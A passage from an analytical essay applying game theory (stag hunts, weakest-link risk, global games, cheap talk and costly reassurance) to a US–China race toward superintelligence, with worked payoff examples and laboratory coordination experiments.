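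A government could *tie its hands*, for example by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another state's survival. These are more convincing in principle, but the strongest versions depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

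But a promise can prevent a war without being fully believable. Suppose B thinks there is a probability k that A will share the stake equally from the next period on, and that otherwise B will get nothing. Waiting is then worth 1 + 4.5k to B. When c is 2, B needs to be 44 per cent confident in A's promise, but when c is 3.5, only 11 per cent. Nuclear weapons thus make weak assurances more useful. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival that already doubts whether a decisive lead is possible, or whether the United States will get one, may need only a little reassurance to stay below the threshold for war.

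Mazarr proposes a matching promise from the potential attackers, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

If war is too costly and no promise is believable, the declining state acquiesces. In the worked example, B does so whenever c is above 4, even though it expects to lose almost everything from the next period on. A real state would probably still look for other ways to recover, such as stealing the leader's research, which Katzke and Futerman regard as an alternative to military action.

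The United States faced a choice of this kind in the early 1950s, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, Eisenhower wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. The United States never started such a war, and the Soviet Union built its arsenal. But the United States could still retaliate against a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, so acquiescence harmed it far less than it would harm a state facing a rival with a decisive lead in AI.

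## How the catastrophe risks of rival projects add up

A state that decides not to attack its rival's project must still choose whether to build its own. If it does, two projects could go wrong instead of one. The second might nearly double the danger, or it might add almost nothing because the first already exposes everyone. In the payoff table, the added danger is the gap between q1 and q2, and it can matter more than L, the size of the catastrophe.

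Suppose a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as being dominated, so L = 1,000, and the other standard values stay the same (g = 5, d = 10, k = 2, q1 = 0.10). A state that holds back while its rival races gets −10 − 100 = −110.

- If a second project adds no risk, joining the race yields −2 − 100 = −102, so the state races.
- If the two risks are independent, joining the race yields −2 − 190 = −192, so the state holds back.

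The catastrophe is equally bad in both cases, and each project alone is equally dangerous. If a second project adds no risk, a state whose rival is racing does 8 points better by racing too, however large the loss L from catastrophe is. Joint racing is therefore an equilibrium even if the catastrophe is human extinction. Joint restraint is also an equilibrium, because a state that broke it would get −95 instead of 0, so the game is a stag hunt. If the projects' risks are independent, holding back is the dominant strategy.

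### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that separate contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three of them with a city's defences. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on everyone's combined work, contributions add up (*total effort*). If the wall is only as good as its lowest point, the smallest contribution determines the city's safety (*weakest link*). If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the largest contribution determines it (*best shot*).

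Precautions against loss of control are close to a weakest-link problem, because one careless project can endanger everyone however careful the others are. Research on how to control AI is closer to a best-shot problem, because one laboratory's solution could protect all the others. The others would have to use it, though, and any that didn't could still endanger everyone.

In theory, free riding is lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this. A government can hope that others will fund safety research, but they cannot make up for carelessness in its own laboratories. Varian shows that under weakest link, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the system is, so any effort by the others beyond that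 participant's level is wasted.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the original article, also allows for cases in between. It ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Every weight is 1 under total effort, while under weakest link the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.

The same idea gives a convenient measure for two AI projects, the ratio (q2 − q1)/q1, which is the risk the second racer adds divided by the risk from the first. The ratio is 0 under weakest link and 1 for a simple sum. Independent risks of 10 per cent give 0.9, so they are much closer to a simple sum than to weakest link. Under best shot, where one careful state is enough to keep everyone safe, the first racer adds no risk and the second adds all of it. With the standard payoffs, a rivalry passes through a stag hunt as L grows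 if the ratio is below 1.6, and through chicken if it is above 1.6.

### Four rules for catastrophe risk

Published models of AI rivalry differ in how they combine the risks, often without much discussion of the choice.

Under *weakest-link risk*, one racing project is enough to create the whole danger, so q2 equals q1. Abraham and colleagues assume this for the shared cost in their RAND model. Fudenberg and Koh's model comes close to this assumption. Its risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, so a trailing firm adds no danger until it takes the lead.

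Under *independent risks*, each project fails independently with probability q1, so the chance that at least one of two projects fails, q2, is 1 − (1 − q1)². Conitzer's model of self-improving AI adds the two risks instead. The results barely differ when risks are small. At 10 per cent per project, the formula gives 19 per cent and the sum gives 20.

A third possibility is *winner-carried risk*, in which only the project that finishes first can cause the catastrophe. The model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a state ends up with a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe, is closest to this rule. If a lone racer always wins, the rule gives the same numbers as weakest link. But if a state that holds back might still finish first with a safe system, its restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe. When L is 1,000, a 7 per cent chance of finishing first is enough to make holding back better than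 matching a racer.

Finally, the danger may come mainly from the race itself, so that q1 is small and q2 is large, as in the earlier chicken example. Roussel and colleagues credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model with first formalising this kind of race to the bottom, in which competition leads developers to skimp on safety. In that model, however, developers choose how careful to be, so the risk depends on their choices instead of being fixed in the payoffs.

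| Rule | q1 | q2 | Racing alone pays if L is below | Matching a racer pays if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 | No limit |
| Winner-carried (a restrained state wins 10% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 39 | 650 |
| Independent | 0.10 | 0.19 | 50 | 89 |
| Mainly from the race | 0.02 | 0.19 | 250 | 47 |

In the last row, the game is chicken when L is between 47 and 250.

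"No limit" holds only if the second project adds exactly zero risk. When L is 100, matching a racer is worthwhile as long as the second project adds less than 8 percentage points of risk. When L is 1,000, it must add less than 0.8 percentage points. To justify joining a race, a government that equates loss of control with extinction would have to show that its own project would add almost no risk.

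The choice of rule also determines whether a careful state has a reason to race against a careless one. Suppose the rival's project carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and the state's own would carry 5 per cent. If only the winner's project matters and each has an even chance of winning, joining the race lowers the total risk from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent. If either project can cause a catastrophe, whichever wins, joining raises the total to 24 per cent. The common argument that the more responsible country should win the race therefore holds only if the careless project becomes harmless once it loses, or if the winner can shut it down. Both are doubtful because a project could lose control of its AI before anyone had won.

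### Which rule fits real projects

If both states train similar systems by similar methods, a flaw in the method will appear in both. The second project then adds less than independence would suggest. The statistical measure of such overlap is the correlation between the two failures, ρ, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always occur together. The risk added by the second project is

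q2 − q1 = (1 − ρ) × q1 × (1 − q1).

With the standard numbers and L at 100, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to make a state match a racer. With L at 1,000, the correlation would have to exceed 0.91, which means that if one project failed, the other would have to fail about 92 per cent of the time.

Rival projects very likely share some risk, because researchers read the same papers and laboratories copy each other's successful techniques. A correlation above 0.9 is much harder to believe, because a loss of control probably requires both a flawed training method and a human mistake, such as giving the system access to the wrong computers, ignoring a warning or switching off a monitor. These mistakes vary between organisations, so two projects with the same flaw won't necessarily both lose control.

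Theft has opposing effects on the combined risk. A stolen model has the same flaws as the original, which makes the two projects' risks more correlated. But the thief may lack the original developer's monitoring tools or the staff who know how the model misbehaves, so the copy may be more dangerous. Theft can also increase the danger when only one state races. If criminals or other governments are likely to steal whatever the leader builds, several copies are likely to exist even if the rival state holds back.

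Losing time for safety work has the opposite effect to shared flaws, because a second racer can make the first one more dangerous. Suppose each project's risk is 10 per cent when it races alone and 15 per cent in a close race. The combined risk is then about 28 per cent instead of 19, and matching a racer stops being worthwhile at an L of 45, just below the level at which racing alone does. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are nearly level. A rival several years behind would put little pressure on the leader, so the same two countries could move from one rule to another as the gap between them closed.

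A third state that refuses to take part makes restraint less valuable, by an amount that depends heavily on the rule for combining risks. Suppose its project carries a 10 per cent risk but is too weak to dominate anyone. With independent risks, the two main rivals' tipping points rise only slightly, from 50 and 89 to about 56 and 99. Under the weakest-link rule, the third state's project already creates the full risk, so nothing the other two do can change it. Racing alone then beats joint restraint by 5 points, and matching a racer beats holding back by 8, whatever the size of L. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though both states fear catastrophe as much as before.

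For two closely matched states, assuming independent risks is a better starting point than the weakest-link rule. Shared flaws reduce the danger that the second project adds and haste increases it, but the added danger is unlikely to be close to zero. If L is in the hundreds or more, that danger favours holding back even if the rival races. The weakest-link rule becomes more realistic when many developers are already racing, because each additional one then adds less to the total risk.

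### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous project can also go ahead by mistake, even if no government wants to dominate the others. Suppose an AI system is too dangerous to launch, and every government able to launch it wants only what is best for the world. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the system safe and launching it. With one government, the chance of a launch is 5 per cent. The chance rises to about 10 per cent with two governments, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten.

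Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all, the most optimistic actor makes the decision. The more actors there are, the further the most optimistic estimate is likely to be from the truth. A government that is alone in thinking a launch is safe therefore has reason to doubt its judgement, however good its scientists are.

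Varian finds a similar pattern in the reliability of systems that many people maintain. If people vary at random in how hard they find the work, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because it depends on whoever finds the work hardest, while a total-effort system becomes more reliable, because it depends on whoever finds it easiest. As in the launch example, the extreme member of the group determines the result, although Varian's participants neglect work because they find it hard, while the governments misread the evidence.

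Two governments could avoid much of the curse by agreeing to launch only if both judged the system safe. The chance of a mistaken launch would fall from about 10 per cent to 0.25 per cent. They would also miss more opportunities. If the system were safe and each government had an 80 per cent chance of recognising this, the chance of a launch would fall from 96 to 64 per cent. That is a small loss if a mistake could be irreversible and a missed opportunity only means waiting. These figures assume that the governments err independently. If they rely on the same flawed safety test, requiring both to agree adds little protection.

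### Minimum-effort experiments

Economists have tested the weakest-link rule on volunteers for decades. The best-known experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. In each round, 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University privately chose an effort level from 1 to 7. They could not talk to each other. Each student earned, in dollars,

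0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium at all seven levels, because a student who moves up alone wastes effort and one who moves down alone lowers the group's minimum. The game is a stag hunt with seven levels instead of two, and all players prefer the same outcome.

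The large groups still ended up at the lowest effort level, 1. Their first choices varied widely, but in all seven sessions at least one student chose 1 in every round after the third, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students did. The researchers then made effort free for several of these groups, and by the fifth round 96 per cent of the students were choosing 7. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent dropped to 1 within five rounds.

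Pairs did much better, as long as the same two people stayed together. According to Crawford, 90 per cent of students in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of several later experiments that also used seven effort levels. The table shows the lowest choice in each group in the fifth round.

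| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

A simple calculation helps explain the pattern. A student who chooses 1 gets 70 cents for certain, while a student who chooses 7 gets $1.30 if everyone else also chooses 7, but only 10 cents if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will do the same. With one partner, the student needs to be at least 50 per cent confident in that person. In a group of 16 whose members choose independently, the student needs to be more than 95 per cent confident in each of the other 15.

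More recent work with a simpler game supports the effect of group size. In *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers*, Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller tested 718 people aged 9 to 18 and found that smaller groups and larger incentives both made the efficient choice more likely.

Large groups can coordinate in the right conditions. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) surveyed the experiments and found that several teams had reproduced the collapse, but that many changes could prevent it. Even costless messages such as "I intend to play action 7" helped, as did cheaper effort and a longer game with smaller stakes in each round. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because real groups can usually talk and observe each other. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski,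 Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025), groups also coordinated better when they bargained over how to share what they had produced.

### From pairs of students to two states

The success of fixed pairs is encouraging for the United States and China, which can't change partners either. The two governments can also talk, and each can see at least some of what the other does. Varian shows that if one participant in a weakest-link system acts first and the other can see the choice, the only equilibrium is the most reliable one. A state could use this by visibly slowing down first, if its rival also preferred joint restraint and could not race in secret afterwards.

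The comparison holds only if the rivalry is already a stag hunt. Unlike a state in a prisoner's dilemma, students in the minimum-effort game could never gain by undercutting a partner who chose 7. The students also had no reason to want their partner to do badly. Under weakest-link risk with L at 30, the AI rivalry is still a prisoner's dilemma, so the behaviour of pairs in these experiments is weak evidence about it.

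A student who chose 7 too early also lost only 60 cents compared with the safe option and could try again in the next round. Many successful pairs may have needed that chance. A state that held back too early could be dominated permanently, so it might never get a second round to build trust. However, racing has no guaranteed payoff like the students' 70 cents, because a racing state is exposed to the catastrophe too. Joint racing remains an equilibrium, but when L is 1,000 and a second racer adds no risk, holding back is the better bet for a state that sees even an 8 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

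The collapse after effort became costly again suggests that agreements that succeed while little is at stake may fail when the stakes rise. Two states might cooperate easily on AI safety as long as neither expects a lead to be decisive, since a state that holds back alone then loses little. Their record of cooperation could be a much weaker guide to their behavior once one of them believed that a lead would bring dominance.

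Two may also be the wrong number of players. If a dozen companies could each cause a loss of control, the results for large groups may be more relevant than those for pairs. Governments can reduce the number by regulating their own companies, whereas students in an experiment could not regulate each other. But governments would have to enforce the rules on every developer able to do serious harm, including any secret military project.

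Weber tested a way to build large groups that cooperate. All five groups that started with 12 members fell to the lowest effort. In other sessions, two people played alone for several rounds, and then others joined gradually until there were 12. Several of these groups kept their minimum effort above 1, and some stayed at the highest level, but only when newcomers could see what the group had done before. An agreement on AI might likewise have a better chance if the United States and China established it first and other countries joined later. The newcomers would need a reliable record of both states' restraint, which is harder to provide for secret AI projects than for choices in an experiment.

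## The stag hunt: restraint that is stable if each side trusts the other

The students in the minimum-effort experiments all preferred the same outcome but had difficulty reaching it together. Katzke and Futerman think that states racing towards superintelligence are in the same position. They call it a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt, and conclude that neither the United States nor China would break a joint restraint if it trusted the other to keep it. The amount of trust needed depends on what a state would lose by holding back alone.

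### The argument for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race, rather than trying to forecast AI themselves. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make racing too dangerous to be worthwhile.

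The rival might attack the project before it succeeds, and Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, energy use and staff would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has a lead that would let it slow down for safety. Secrecy also gives the rival more reason to attack, because the rival can't keep up by stealing the research.

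A second danger is loss of control, made worse by the same rapid progress that would make a lead decisive. The last is tyranny at home. A coup would become much easier, because the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably defeat their domestic opponents too. Katzke and Futerman think a hurried, secret project would be unlikely to preserve the liberal democracy that advocates of an American race want to protect.

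If these dangers are large enough, a state prefers joint restraint to racing alone. With the standard numbers and L at 30, racing alone is worth 2 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If war and domestic upheaval add an expected loss of 5 for each state whenever either races, racing alone is worth −3 and the game becomes a stag hunt.

An agreement in a stag hunt needs little enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the race itself may be enough to sustain it. They contrast their view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

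The argument applies only to governments that accept both assumptions, and a government that wants faster AI for ordinary economic reasons may accept neither. It also treats the concentration of power as a drawback, but a leader who expects to hold that power may want it. An authoritarian government has no democracy to lose, though its leaders might fear the people running the project.

### A payoff table that reads backwards

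Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with this table.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The table matches the stag hunt described in the text only if the column player's payoff is listed first. A state that defects alone then gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0. In the standard notation, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. Game theorists usually list the row player's payoff first. Under that convention, a state whose rival defects would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation would be dominant, so the game would be harmony, and neither state would need to trust the other.

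### How much confidence a state needs

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. The two are equal when p is

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

This is the *required confidence*. P − S is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. In the table above, with the column player's payoff first, p* is 1/(8 + 1), or 1/9. A state would hold back even if it thought its rival was eight times as likely to race as to hold back.

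Now suppose holding back alone means subjugation, so S falls from 0 to −20, while joint restraint is still worth 10 and a joint race 1. The confidence each side needs that the other will hold back rises to 21/29, or about 0.72.

This matters for the claim that imperfect verification is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue that the required confidence, p*, falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens, and that the dangers of a race make this gap very wide. They are right that p* is always below certainty in a stag hunt. But the gap between the equilibria is R − P, which doesn't appear in the formula for p*. A worse joint race lowers p* only if the payoff from holding back alone falls by less than the payoff from racing together.

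In their example of a state on the verge of superintelligence, the state needs much more confidence in its rival than their table implies. Building it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, so abstaining is safer only if the state is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will abstain too.

The standard numbers, with independent risks of 10 per cent, show both effects.

| Shared loss (L) | Joint restraint beats a joint race by | p* if being dominated costs 10 | p* if being dominated costs 20 |
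|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 12.5 | 86% | 96% |
| 60 | 13.4 | 72% | 93% |
| 70 | 15.3 | 46% | 85% |
| 80 | 17.2 | 21% | 78% |

A worse catastrophe lowers the required confidence, as Katzke and Futerman expect. But if a government dreads domination twice as much, a comfortable 46 per cent becomes 85 per cent. (The coordination game of Abraham and colleagues, with a shared cost of 3, requires 53 per cent.)

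How good inspections must be depends on how much the states already trust each other. Suppose inspectors never accuse an innocent state but sometimes miss a guilty one. The next table gives the share of violations they must catch for a clean report to raise a state's confidence to p*.

| Case | p* | Starting from 50% trust | Starting from 20% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's table | 11% | None | None |
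| Standard numbers, L = 70 | 46% | None | 71% |
| Katzke and Futerman's table with S = −20 | 72% | 62% | 90% |
| Standard numbers, L = 70, domination costs 20 | 85% | 83% | 96% |
| Katzke and Futerman's verge-of-building example | 90% | 89% | 97% |

Imperfect verification can therefore be enough, but two governments that distrust each other and dread subjugation would need inspectors who miss almost nothing.

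### Other versions of the argument

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a simple model. Either side would win if it built superintelligence alone, and each has an even chance if both build. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, unless the winner loses control, in which case both suffer the catastrophe. If q is the chance of losing control, a state stops wanting to race alone once q is above

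g / (g + L).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The essay concludes that an agreement is feasible given the risk estimates of most Western AI chiefs, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more.

Restraint can be feasible and still require a lot of trust. At the crossing point itself, a state would need complete confidence that its rival will also show restraint. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence is 63 per cent at a 15 per cent risk and 44 per cent at a 20 per cent risk. The essay correctly notes that the crossing point doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the required confidence does. At a 20 per cent risk, it rises from 44 to 71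 per cent if losing is five times as bad as winning is good.

Katja Grace has made a less formal case for years. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she grants that the competitors are going fast and say they are racing, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds. One reader extended the image to competitors who all live inside the same walls and drag their horses into different districts. Another objected that a side beaten by a rival with an obedient AI would be at that rival's mercy. Both readers have a point, and together they describe a stag hunt, since the first explains why a state might not want to race alone and the second why it might not want to hold back alone.

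*The Selfish Moratorium*, from an ethics group at KU Leuven, accepts that the prisoner's dilemma fits many technological competitions, but objects that critics of a pause rely on a hidden assumption about how bad losing control would be. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also see a stag hunt. Their "stag" includes mutual trade and the prevention of mistakes, such as military escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. Their version could therefore hold even if superintelligence were impossible, but it is less useful for judging whether a state would give up a chance to dominate.

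Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security in November, hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states the stag hunt's condition that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which wouldn't require either government to believe in the other's good intentions. This matters because each country sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The p in the formula is a belief about what the rival will do, and a state can hold that belief without liking or trusting the rival's leaders.

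### Secrecy, defeat and one-sided restraint

Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, objects that superintelligence is unlike nuclear weapons. A state can build warheads without firing them, and can fire back if attacked, but building superintelligence is the same act as firing it. A state that holds back while its rival builds in secret will have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

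The 50 per cent figure is right only if catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good, which few people believe. The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss. Nuclear deterrence restrains an attacker because the victim can retaliate, whereas a state in the AI stag hunt holds back from racing alone because its own project might escape its control. If a government became convinced that it had solved the control problem, it would no longer have that reason to hold back, whatever its rival thought.

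Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that governments alarmed enough to negotiate would also understand that a few months' lead could be decisive. He expects any arms control to be very unstable if the race is tight, because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too rewarding. An article in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, since cooperation could let both powers reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them.

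These positions are compatible. Closely matched states have a lot to gain from a truce, because neither can expect to win if both race. But a short burst of cheating could also decide the outcome, which raises the payoff from cheating (T) and lowers the payoff from being cheated (S). A close match therefore makes the truce more valuable, but each side also needs more confidence in the other to keep it.

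An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which states race despite a high probability of catastrophe because they consider guaranteed defeat worse. This accurately describes a state that expects its rival to race. But if the rival held back, defeat would no longer be guaranteed, so the state might not race. The suicide region may therefore be the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, which the states could leave only together.

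Finally, campaigners may be able to slow only one side. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports Scott Alexander's worry that the AI safety movement would mostly slow the United States, leaving less careful people elsewhere to finish first. This is a good argument against a unilateral American pause, but not against a joint one.

### Why both states may race anyway

Two governments may race even if they agree that they are in a stag hunt, where joint restraint would be better for both. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could establish trust by showing that they are reliably rational. But a rational state races if it expects its rival to race, so each state could know that the other is rational and still expect it to race.

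One way to predict the outcome is to assume that a state with no idea what to expect treats its rival's two actions as equally likely. It then holds back if p* is below one half and races if p* is above. In a symmetric game, the equilibrium this test selects is called *risk-dominant*. Restraint is risk-dominant in Katzke and Futerman's table, but racing becomes risk-dominant if S falls to −20. With the standard numbers, the rivalry is a stag hunt when L is between 50 and about 89, and restraint is risk-dominant only when L is above 68.

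In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason to take this test seriously. In their *global games*, each player observes the payoffs with a small error. Here, each government would make its own slightly inaccurate estimate of L.

- Below 50, a government races whatever its rival does.
- At 51, it would need to be 97 per cent confident of its rival's restraint. But the rival's estimate may well be below 50, so the government races.
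- At 52, it knows that a rival with an estimate of 51 would race, so it races too, and the same reasoning carries on upwards.
- Similar reasoning runs downwards from 89, above which a government holds back whatever its rival does.

The two chains meet at an L of about 68, where a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back is indifferent between racing and holding back. If L is actually 60 and the errors are small, both governments race, although each would be 13.4 points better off if both held back.

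### How a small doubt can spread

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, find that restraint can break down even if the two governments' estimates are independent. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows how great a burden arming would be for itself, financially or otherwise, but not for the other. For a few governments, the burden is so small that they would arm whatever the rival did. The model also fits AI if the risks of two projects simply add up, because the burden of arming can then stand for the expected harm from a state's own project.

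Suppose a state that races alone gains 0.5, before subtracting the harm it expects from its own project, and a state that matches a racing rival avoids a loss of 10. Each government's estimate of the harm from its own project is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9. About 6 per cent of governments have an estimate below 0.5, and they race whatever the other state does.

A government with an estimate of 1 would hold back if it trusted its rival. But there is a 6 per cent chance that the rival always races. Racing is therefore worth 0.94 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 10, or about 1.03 with unrounded figures, which is slightly more than the expected harm of 1. So this government races too, and the share that races rises to about 11 per cent. This leads governments with somewhat higher estimates to race, and the share grows to 18, 24 and then 31 per cent. After twelve steps, every government races,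 although 94 per cent of them would have preferred joint restraint to racing alone.

Every government races in the only equilibrium whenever the distribution of costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the *multiplier condition*, no matter how few governments always want to race. The condition requires that, for every possible cost, the share of governments whose cost is at or below it, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, is at least as large as that cost.

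A gap in the distribution can stop the process. If 5 per cent of governments see no danger and the rest put the harm between 6 and 9, even the least worried of that majority would race only if it thought its rival was at least 58 per cent likely to race. It puts that chance at 5 per cent, so it does not race. The outcome therefore depends on how many governments are slightly less cautious than the next, as well as on how many are reckless.

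Robert Jervis attributed such spirals to irrationality, but every government in this model reasons correctly. The spiral requires distrust on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström find that it could not occur if one government's preferences were public knowledge. This would give an open government an advantage, but only if outsiders could see its secret projects as clearly as its public debates.

### Talk

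Arms control talks might seem useless here, because a state loses nothing by promising restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such promises are especially unconvincing in a stag hunt, because even a state that plans to race wants its rival to hold back. With the standard numbers and L at 70, a state that races gets −2 if its rival holds back and −15.3 if its rival races too, so a state will promise restraint whether or not it plans to race.

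Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk works. Before choosing, each government sends either a conciliatory message, "Dove", or an aggressive one, "Hawk". Governments fall into three groups.

| Government | Message | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (high cost of arming) | Dove | Holds back if both said Dove |
| Fairly tough (low cost) | Hawk | Holds back only if both said Hawk |
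| Very tough (lowest cost) | Dove | Arms after two Doves |

If one government says Dove and the other says Hawk, both arm. A very tough government says Dove because it hopes to arm against a trusting opponent. A fairly tough government mainly wants to match its rival, so it says Hawk in order to know what the rival will do. The fairly tough governments thus identify themselves, which creates the gap that stops the contagion. Normal governments can then trust a rival that says Dove, at a small risk of being wrong. If the temptation to arm alone is small enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

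Baliga and Sjöström see historical parallels to their model, in which two aggressive speeches can, surprisingly, lead to peace. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Winston Churchill's proposed "naval holiday" for 1913 was a sincere Dove message that Germany answered with a Hawk message. Hitler's 1935 agreement to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one was an insincere Dove message. Such talk also fails if the advantage of moving first is so large that the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

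### Costly reassurance

A state can also show its intentions through action. In Andrew Kydd's 1997 model, which Baliga and Sjöström discuss, "greedy" states want war and "security seekers" want peace, and a state's early arms decisions can reveal which type it is. Kydd later developed a theory of costly reassurance, in which a state earns trust by making a concession that a greedy state would be unwilling to make.

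Suppose, using the standard numbers, that both states will race unless one makes such a concession to reassure the other. A cautious state, with L at 70, gains 15.3 if its concession leads to joint restraint instead of a joint race. A greedy state, with L at 30, would make the concession as a trick and then race alone, raising its payoff from −7.7 to 2, a gain of 9.7. If the concession itself lowers a state's payoff by 12, it is worthwhile for the cautious state but not for the greedy one, so the rival can believe it.

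If the greedy state gained 12 from dominance instead of 5, it would gain 16.7 from the trick. The cautious state would then lose more from any concession large enough to deter the trick than it would gain from joint restraint. This kind of reassurance fails when the rival most needs it, because the gains from deception are largest when a lead is most decisive.

A better signal requires less sacrifice from an honest state than from a dishonest one. Admitting inspectors is an obvious candidate, since a state with a secret project has much more to hide. But even an honest state has military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable if an agreement covers only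 frontier AI projects.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's model on 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once with an anonymous partner and chose between arming and holding back, which were given neutral labels. A computer assigned each player a type, with a 10 per cent chance of being "aggressive", 40 per cent "fairly aggressive" and 50 per cent "normal". Players knew only their own type. If two normal players both held back, each earned 14 points, worth £7.

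| | Players who armed without talk | Players who armed after exchanging messages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier condition not met | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Multiplier condition met | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Talk greatly reduced arming. On average, a group of 40 would include about four aggressive players, who gained by arming whatever their partner did, so arming after talk was about as rare as it could be.

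The multiplier condition had no statistically significant effect, but the test was weak. Khan lowered normal players' cost of arming, which raised the confidence they needed in a partner's restraint from one third to one half. If they expected both other types to arm, they faced a 50 per cent chance of meeting an armed partner, which left them indifferent between arming and holding back. Without the condition, the same expectation gives normal players a reason to hold back, so half of all players should arm, close to the 22 of 40 who did.

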